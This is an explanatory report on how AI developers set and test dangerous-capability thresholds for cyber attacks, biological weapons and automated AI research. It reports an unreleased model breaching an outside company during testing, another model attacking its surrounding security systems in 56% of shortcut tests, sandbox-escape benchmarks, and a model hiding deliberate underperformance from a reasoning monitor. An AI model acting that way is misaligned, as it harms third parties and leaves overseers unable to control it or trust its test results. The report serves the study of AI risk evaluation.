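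Forecasters haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* mentions a 2021 review of 64 resolved questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated it. Since then, their errors have mostly been underestimates. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

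According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the participants in that tournament were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended past trends. A developer planning its safeguards might do better to extend the trend in its own test scores than to ask experts when they expect a model to cross a threshold.

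Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters predicted that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists.

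Another group of forecasters made the opposite mistake, overestimating how much AI would help with practical work. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI models to complete all three, against 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the novices with AI.

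Experts expected AI to pass the written test much later than it did and to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. Someone who made both mistakes would be surprised by the pass and then overestimate what it implied about AI's usefulness in the laboratory. After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They still expected the models to become more useful, and predicted that 11% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2030.

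## Where the task is itself the harm: cyber attack thresholds

Breaking into a web browser is itself harmful, and testers can check directly whether a model can do it by having it attack a copy of the browser on an isolated computer. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is dangerous even if it can do nothing else, so it hardly matters whether it has general intelligence.

### Damage without general intelligence

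In June 2017 a self-spreading program called NotPetya wiped computers in Ukraine, its intended target, and crippled firms elsewhere, such as the Danish shipping company Maersk. The program couldn't converse, learn or make plans, but the White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives large-scale cyber attacks as one example of the harm a narrow system could do. It predicts that if AI progress stays uneven, the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

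A program that only finds software flaws needs somebody to use them, but plenty of criminals can already pick a victim, demand a ransom and launder the money. Most of them lack a supply of unknown flaws in well-defended software, because few people have the skill to find them. A system that provides only the flaws removes that obstacle, so narrow competence is enough for serious harm if it covers the part of the job that attackers find hardest.

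It is less clear how serious the harm would be. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya, the most famous attack of its kind, caused far less, so a flaw-finding system would have to make a much worse attack possible to reach that level.

### Capability and harm

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects to inferring harm from capability. It argues that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, which a capable system doesn't automatically have. In its example, an attacker uses AI to send a fraudulent email to a company's employee. The attacker scans social media, picks a target, writes a personal message and uses the stolen password. Many of these steps look innocent in isolation, and the harm comes from how the attacker combines them.

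The essay also warns that the easier a skill is to test, the less it usually resembles real professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that is weak evidence that it could practise law. Exploits are also easy to test, but an intruder with a working exploit must still choose a worthwhile target, keep access after the first machine restarts, and stay hidden long enough to do damage.

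One reply is that a human attacker can supply the missing parts. Another is that models now manage much more of the sequence themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes test results from the security company Irregular. Astra completed nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, compared with six for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's tests of separate skills, Astra succeeded every time at exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at avoiding detection.

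Poor evasion limits some attacks more than others. Suppose that each attempt to break in succeeds with probability $p$, and that each failure alerts the defenders and ends the attack with probability $q$. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who keeps trying will get in before the alarm sounds with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

If one attempt in ten succeeds and half of the failures raise the alarm, the attacker gets in 18% of the time. If only one failure in twenty raises the alarm, the attacker gets in 69% of the time. Someone who looks for flaws in their own copy of the software has a $q$ of zero and can fail any number of times without being noticed. So a model that is bad at hiding may be a poor intruder but still excellent at finding exploits. Unreliability, which the essay considers a major barrier to useful AI agents, is also much less of a barrier when failed attempts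 have so little consequence for the attacker.

The essay's other objection is that AI also helps defenders, who can use it to find and fix their own flaws first. It argues for measuring the balance between attack and defence rather than attack alone. OpenAI's experts had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws it found, which supports the point. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. The balance therefore depends on who gets the model first and how quickly patches spread, and a test of the model can't measure either.

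The essay also argues that training models to refuse is unlikely to stop misuse, because a model can't tell whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for Sol. But OpenAI warns that users can combine permissible steps across several sessions and accounts into a harmful operation.

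An exploit score is informative, even though the objection is right that it doesn't estimate expected damage. A model that can build working exploits for well-defended software removes one of the main obstacles to an attack, and the developer can know this without knowing who will attack whom.

### The evidence on Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before, after a few days of tests. Without waiting for proof, it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules.

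OpenAI replaced much of its testing before it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. It retired both of the benchmarks it had used for the High level because of saturation, which means that models scored so high that the tests no longer separated them. The newer tests did separate Astra from Sol:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
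| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to the kind that contains models inside OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (run by Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (run by Irregular) | Carry out long attack scenarios | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The expert-led assessments most closely matched the wording of the threshold, which concerns unknown flaws in hardened systems (those with extra protection against attack). In ordinary security research with AI, a person steers the model away from dead ends, but OpenAI allowed its experts only to supervise for safety and check the results, not to offer ideas. Astra received a goal, the target's source code, standard research tools and web access, and could split the work among up to 64 subordinate agents.

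Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts realised that this version lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also needed no more than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. The mistake with the browser shows that even when the task is itself the harm, a test can be easier than a real attack if the tester sets up the target badly. The mistake was easy to correct because the real target was available.

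Irregular's results are less clear-cut. Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The results may differ because Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. The two groups may also have had different standards for "hardened".

The threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's experts described two successes, which could be too few on a strict reading. OpenAI read "many" loosely, which seems sensible because the alternative was to wait for Astra to break into more critical systems.

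### Attacks from memory

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it looks. The benchmark uses 41 publicly known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, a grading program checks for 16 abilities, the last of which is running any code the attacker likes. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and running arbitrary code in any attempt earns all 16 points. The final score is the average across the flaws, so a model that got half marks on one flaw and full marks on the rest would score 98.8%. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried.

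The difficulty is contamination, meaning that the test's problems or answers appeared in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to build a working attack on the intended flaw. It then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control.

Whether contamination matters depends on what the test is for. An attack recalled from training data harms someone with an outdated browser as much as an original one would, so contamination doesn't make the model any safer. But the Critical threshold concerns undiscovered flaws, where memory helps much less. A high score from memory could therefore be a false alarm at the Critical level and still correctly indicate a danger to people with outdated software.

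OpenAI addressed the concern about memorization with a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than Sol did and wrote much less text. Astra also used two previously unknown flaws, which is stronger evidence because nothing had been published about them for it to remember. The 20 flaws are now public, however, and a later model may well train on them, in which case the set would no longer be a fresh test.

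Two other tests also guard against contamination. ExploitGym, with 869 challenges, gives credit only if a second AI system confirms that the model used the intended flaw, and SRE-Bench uses programs its makers wrote privately. Both help testers judge what a model can work out for itself, but a tester who wants to know what an attacker could do should also count successes that came from memory or an unintended route.

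### Special-purpose systems

Special-purpose systems could find and exploit software flaws before large language models existed. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which seven automated systems attacked each other's software and repaired their own. The winner, Mayhem, then came last in a contest against teams of some of the world's best human hackers.

DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge asked systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. In the final, in August 2025, the seven entrants together found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software. Each task cost about $152 on average.

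These systems were narrow products that only found and repaired flaws, but they combined conventional security tools with general-purpose language models. They are evidence that finding flaws doesn't require a general-purpose product, but not that it can be done this well without a general-purpose model inside the product. Their results aren't directly comparable with Astra's, because the contest rewarded finding and fixing flaws, whereas most of OpenAI's tests require a working attack.

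OpenAI didn't treat any of its models as High in cybersecurity until February 2026, six months after the final. By then, teams had built systems from earlier models that found unknown flaws cheaply and without human help. Their results show how much specialised software can add to a model, so a developer that tests the model without such software may set its safeguards too low. The results don't prove that the earlier models deserved a High rating, because finding a flaw is only part of an attack.

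### The July breach

In July 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model breached an outside company's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed as High, was also involved. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a separate rating for the unreleased model, but it can't have been rated Critical, since Astra was the first model to receive that rating.

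Several critics thought the rating was wrong. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the unreleased model seemed to meet the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on "a plain reading", but noted that the threshold mentions exploits "of all severity levels", so it might require deeper control of an operating system than the breach had shown. Astra later demonstrated that kind of control in the expert-led tests. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the July models were Critical.

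High may have been the right rating. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a High model as one that can build working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex intrusions. Such a model could plausibly break into a company. If the rating was right, the rules attached to it were too weak, because the breach happened before release and OpenAI's full safeguards during development apply only at Critical.

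Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that Epoch AI already expected frontier models to be capable of such an attack, based on benchmarks and expert assessments.

A capability threshold also doesn't measure what a model tends to do. After the breach, OpenAI built a test with very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting shortcut, attacking the surrounding security systems, which was the behavior that had caused it. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests. Astra, which has the higher danger rating, never did. OpenAI cautions that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

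Low scores need similar caution. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that its real scores were fake, but it does make a failed test less reassuring than with earlier models.

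Anthropic had a more basic gap because it has no cyber threshold. Axios reports that after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they announced that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

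Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's published cyber thresholds had explicitly included the danger of finding cryptographic weaknesses. OpenAI's cover exploits and attacks on hardened targets, so a cryptographic weakness would count only once someone could turn it into a working attack. A browser flaw affects one browser, and its maker can send out a fix, but a flaw in a widely used encryption method could affect every product that relies on it, and replacing the method everywhere could take years.

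Google DeepMind's threshold covers any help with cyber attacks that adds enough expected harm. That includes cryptography, but the threshold is too general to direct testers to it. OpenAI's wording is easier to test but covers less, and its automated cyber tests for Astra dealt with software flaws and working out how programs function. A model could fail all of these tests and still break a cipher, because that is mainly a mathematical problem. The models' progress on open mathematical problems would have given an earlier warning, but no company's cyber threshold takes it into account.

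## Where tests stand in for the harm: biological and chemical weapons thresholds

OpenAI could let Astra attack a copy of a browser because breaking the copy hurt nobody. A biological attack cannot be tested harmlessly in the same way. A developer that directly tested whether its model could help a novice make a weapon would be running a weapons programme, so it has to rely on stand-in tests.

### What developers test instead

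The easiest tests to run consist of factual questions. One widely used set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) think many of these questions resemble a science quiz. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* records sceptics' objection that a model can do well on such questions by repeating what anyone could have looked up.

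Troubleshooting tests are harder, because the model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory or what to do about it. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker, question the model at length and judge whether its help would work. Some companies also run uplift trials. By Ho and Berg's count in mid-2025, automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

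Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A written exam on the rules of the road has high construct validity as a test of knowledge of those rules, but much lower validity as a test of driving ability. The novice thresholds concern what a person and a model can do together, so a test that only the model takes doesn't measure the person's contribution.

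A test can also reward a skill that an attacker doesn't need. The research group FutureHouse made one set of questions by planting errors in published laboratory procedures for the model to find. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

The evidence on chemical weapons is even thinner. OpenAI relies on biological results here, which assumes that biological and chemical skills come together. That isn't obvious, since knowing why a cell culture died is little evidence that someone can handle toxic chemicals.

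### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known troubleshooting test comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, 172 of which include an image. The questions cover laboratory methods and failed experiments but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The writers aimed for practical problems whose answers aren't on the internet.

Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. One mistake loses the whole question, so scores look low. If someone judges each of $k$ statements correctly with probability $p$, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting the question right is

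$$p^k$$

When each question has six statements, a person who judges about 78% of statements correctly gets only 23% of questions right. At 90% per statement, the score rises to 53%. A modest difference in knowledge can therefore more than double the score.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them, a result that most forecasters had not expected until after 2030.

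Developers still use the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, places the Beam model among the best performers, but only on the questions without images, where experts scored 21.1%. This excludes more than half the test, including any question that depends on looking at a sample, which is a large part of laboratory work. The report describes the score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

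Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave this test and seven others to novices working at a computer. On the virology test, novices with AI models scored 27.7%, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, and experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices with AI models scored 41.3%, novices with only the internet scored 10.4%, and experts without AI scored 31.0%.

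Novices' overall accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, though each answered many.

The one exception was a long virology design problem, on which novices with AI did no better than those without it (53% against 58%). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that AI would have helped most with finding it.

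So by early 2026 there was good evidence that AI could lift a novice above an expert on paper.

### Novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the same thing happens in a laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 people, chosen at random, had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

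The five tasks modelled reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus used in gene therapy. The fifth was measuring RNA. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included useless ones.

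| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who completed the study as planned | 79.7% | 62.5% |

So few people finished that the first row is weak evidence about AI's effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

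Hong and colleagues did find signs that AI helped. If AI made no difference, gaps as large as those in the second and third rows would appear about 6% and 2.5% of the time, respectively. Participants with AI also grew their cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

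The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 don't help novices in the laboratory by a very large amount, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. For comparison, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double.

### How both results can be true

The trial that found the small uplift included o3, the model that had outscored 94% of virologists.

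This is partly because experts write the test questions. They know which details matter and use the right terms. A novice may not know what to ask, and can't tell when an answer is wrong. Even at a computer, the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often did worse than the models did alone, so they weren't getting all the help the models could give.

The novices in the laboratory may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph, and a model can't assess cells without one. But Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use nor more photographs predicted success at growing cells, so it isn't clear that using the models differently would have helped much. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

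The models were also wrong quite often. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection by comparing sequences on a screen. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those.

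| Stage of the DNA task, AI group | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

By the first count, 12 of 56 people succeeded, so poor laboratory technique seemed to be the main obstacle. By the corrected count, about 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and the same share had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

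Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. A new trial could therefore find more uplift even if participants' manual skills were no better.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to put into words, such as telling at a glance that cells are unhealthy. Many biosecurity specialists think that making a biological weapon requires a great deal of it, and that a language model can't supply it. Like Bar-Hillel's argument about translation, this is a claim about what a task requires, and either part of it could be wrong even if the other is right.

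In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites the Soviet Union's transfer of anthrax weapon production to a new plant in Kazakhstan. The staff there had detailed written procedures and samples, but they couldn't make the weapon until scientists from the original institute came to work beside them. Achieving production took five years, much of it spent adapting the process to local conditions, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

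She argues that teams build up some of this knowledge collectively and lose it when their members separate. Once someone has the organism, making a weapon still takes many stages, each requiring its own skills, and a failure at any stage can ruin the rest. A chatbot that helps with one stage may therefore make little difference overall. A novice also can't check the chatbot's advice, which seems to be what happened with the DNA task.

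In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the second part of the claim. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry from the internet and built a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for recreating a known virus. The reasoning, as *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains, is that "tacit knowledge" is a label for several separate abilities, and a model may be able to put each of them into words, after which the knowledge is no longer tacit.

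The bomb-maker shows that difficult, dangerous work doesn't always need formal training. His case is weaker evidence about viruses, which he never worked with, and one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed. The conversations with models have the same weakness as a written test. An expert recognised the advice as good, but that doesn't show a beginner could have followed it. Beginners with newer models later struggled in Active Site's laboratory.

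Specialists had expected growing cells to be the task in that trial that depended on tacit knowledge, because students usually learn it from a mentor. But more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Many people in the AI group failed at choosing pieces of DNA, even though everything they needed was written down and a computer should have excelled at it. The specialists had misjudged which parts were hard, much as people once did with chess and vision.

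Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, suggest replacing the single barrier with a scale of skills ranked by how long they take to learn. On this scale, pipetting takes days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Running a procedure correctly takes weeks to months, adapting it to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples suggest that the advanced skills matter too, though those examples come from state programmes producing industrial quantities. The disagreement is over which skills misuse requires, and establishing whether tacit knowledge exists would not settle it.

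AI is also improving, unevenly, at both routine laboratory work and expert judgement. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, a routine procedure, and that all three real runs worked after the model had corrected its coding errors. A person with such a robot needs less manual skill. Models seem weaker at expert judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the five, met 40.8% of the criteria based on the scientists' actual decisions. Short hints improved the answers, which suggests that the models often had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it unprompted.

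### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that access to information through the language models then available did not meaningfully raise the risk of an attack beyond that of having the internet. Five months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3, its stronger safeguards against weapons misuse. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" because it had not established that the model had passed the threshold but could no longer clearly rule the danger out.

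By February 2026, Anthropic was describing this as a lasting "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence and found the results ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

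The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to prepare and cost $1.9 million, according to an account by a researcher who helped run it (METR, 2026). Four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory. The account proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests are still informative. That would work only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights.

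Anthropic's choice to add the safeguards anyway was reasonable, since even a modest chance of a pandemic justifies classifiers that most users never notice. But Anthropic admits that a company unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking competitors and governments to act.

Ho and Berg reached much the same verdict on the safeguards in June 2025, but criticized the tests behind them. Most of the public question sets were saturated, and the companies described their private tests in so little detail that outsiders had to take their word for the results. In one trial, Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so a model would have to score 125%, which is impossible unless the scale went past 100%. Anthropic didn't say whether it did.

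The example points to a general problem with stating uplift as a multiple. If more than a fifth of people can already do a task without AI, no AI system can reach a fivefold threshold on it. In Active Site's trial, 55% of the internet-only group grew cells, so AI could have raised the success rate by a factor of about 1.8 at most.

Ho and Berg also complained that the tests left out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. The companies have partly conceded this. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and that it was funding longer studies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built them because tests made from the tidy charts in published papers may miss how ambiguous real results are. The set is a better test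 of laboratory reasoning, but it still doesn't involve a novice working with the model.

Secrecy is harder to resolve. Ho and Berg accept that publishing a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker, but they note that companies also leave out harmless details, such as how hard they tried to draw out a model's best performance. Four of the eight companies they examined had published no biological tests.

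### Biological design models

All of these tests assume a general-purpose model that talks someone through the work, but biological design models are special-purpose systems that learn from data such as DNA sequences and propose new ones. Transformer uses biology as its main example of danger without general intelligence, arguing that an expert who wanted to make a new weapon would need only a model very good at biology.

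Researchers at the Arc Institute used Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. They built the most promising designs, and some produced working viruses, according to Igiogbe (2026) in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*. Igiogbe notes that producing a working design is different from understanding why it works. That difference hardly matters for safety, because a model could produce a harmful design without understanding it, just as Deep Blue beat Kasparov without being able to explain checkmate.

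Some of the excitement is overdone. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), a post by a blogger with some academic background in bacteriophages, compares the work to training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of one poem, and then giving it that poem's opening line. If the model produces a recognisable variation on the poem, that doesn't prove it can write poetry. On this view, the experiment shows that AI can vary a well-studied virus, which is far from inventing a dangerous one. The blogger would still like the research to stop.

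Even so, these models expose a gap in the thresholds. A model that reads only DNA couldn't attempt the Virology Capabilities Test, so a failing score wouldn't show that it was safe. Company policies cover the companies' own models, and New York's law will apply only to large developers, which leaves out most academic groups. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that research in this area is moving faster than regulation.

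A design model is of little use to beginners, who wouldn't know what to request or how to build the result, but language models may be changing that. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents based on language models could begin operating specialised biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. A developer might test its language model without these tools and find nothing alarming, while the tools' makers might not test them with novices because they expect only specialists to use them. Lee and colleagues recommend directly testing what agents can design.

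## Where the task signals a wider ability: thresholds for automated AI research

Fixing a bug in another model's training code is an indicator task. AI companies test whether a model can do it because such a model might also be able to do the rest of a researcher's job, and so speed up AI development. Hofstadter reasoned similarly about chess, treating skill at one demanding task as a sign of wider ability.

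### Coding skill and research skill

Suppose a model can turn any clear description of an experiment into working code, but can't distinguish promising experiments from pointless ones. It would pass every coding test, yet a laboratory that relied only on copies of it would make no progress. A company that treated the coding tests as proof of research ability would wrongly conclude that the model had crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

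But AI companies still have human researchers, who may have more good ideas than time to try them. For such a company, a model that only writes code could matter a great deal. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives a rough idea of how much. If coding and running experiments takes up a fraction $f$ of researchers' time, and AI makes that part $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

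$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If AI makes coding 20 times faster, research goes 1.9 times as fast when coding was half of the job. When coding was 90% of the job, research goes 6.9 times as fast, even though the model contributes no judgement. In both cases, the model would still fall short of a threshold that requires it to replace a researcher, so the danger would be missed.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the risk from automated R&D was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction.

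The formula leaves out computing power. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for computers to run them. The amount of code produced is also a misleading measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

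### How Anthropic changed its threshold

Anthropic's 2023 policy tested for autonomy with tasks related to self-copying. Anthropic downgraded those tasks in October 2024, and its main autonomy threshold then concerned AI research. It has since reworded that threshold more than once. The table compares versions 2.2 (2025), 3.0 (2026) and 3.4 (2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. "Effective scaling" means growth in computing power, adjusted for how efficiently developers use it.

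| Version | When a model or the company reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Lower level: the model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic. Higher level: it can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research |

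Under version 2.2, Anthropic could rule out both levels with an easier test of whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. This test makes sense for ruling out danger, since a model that can't do such tasks is unlikely to replace a researcher. A pass meant only that Anthropic had to start testing for the full threshold.

By February 2026 models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer they could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR notes that even if everyone gave that answer, the true chance could have been anywhere from 0% to 50%.

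Five people initially gave a higher estimate. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misread the threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, though one of the five never directly answered the question. METR thought the follow-up might have nudged people towards reassuring answers, since Anthropic didn't question those whose first answers were already reassuring. METR (2026) still accepted that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research.

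The second half of the July wording is an outcome-based trigger, which depends on how the pace of progress changes, regardless of which skills caused the change. A model with no research judgement could meet it. This removes the need to infer research ability from a coding test, but someone has to measure the pace of progress and work out why it changed.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' worth of progress in one year, and illustrates this with round numbers. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and also become 3 times as efficient with it. Effective scale then grows 9-fold. A second year like that would multiply it by 9 again, so a doubled rate means

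$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

in a single year. Doubling the yearly multiplier to 18 would fall far short.

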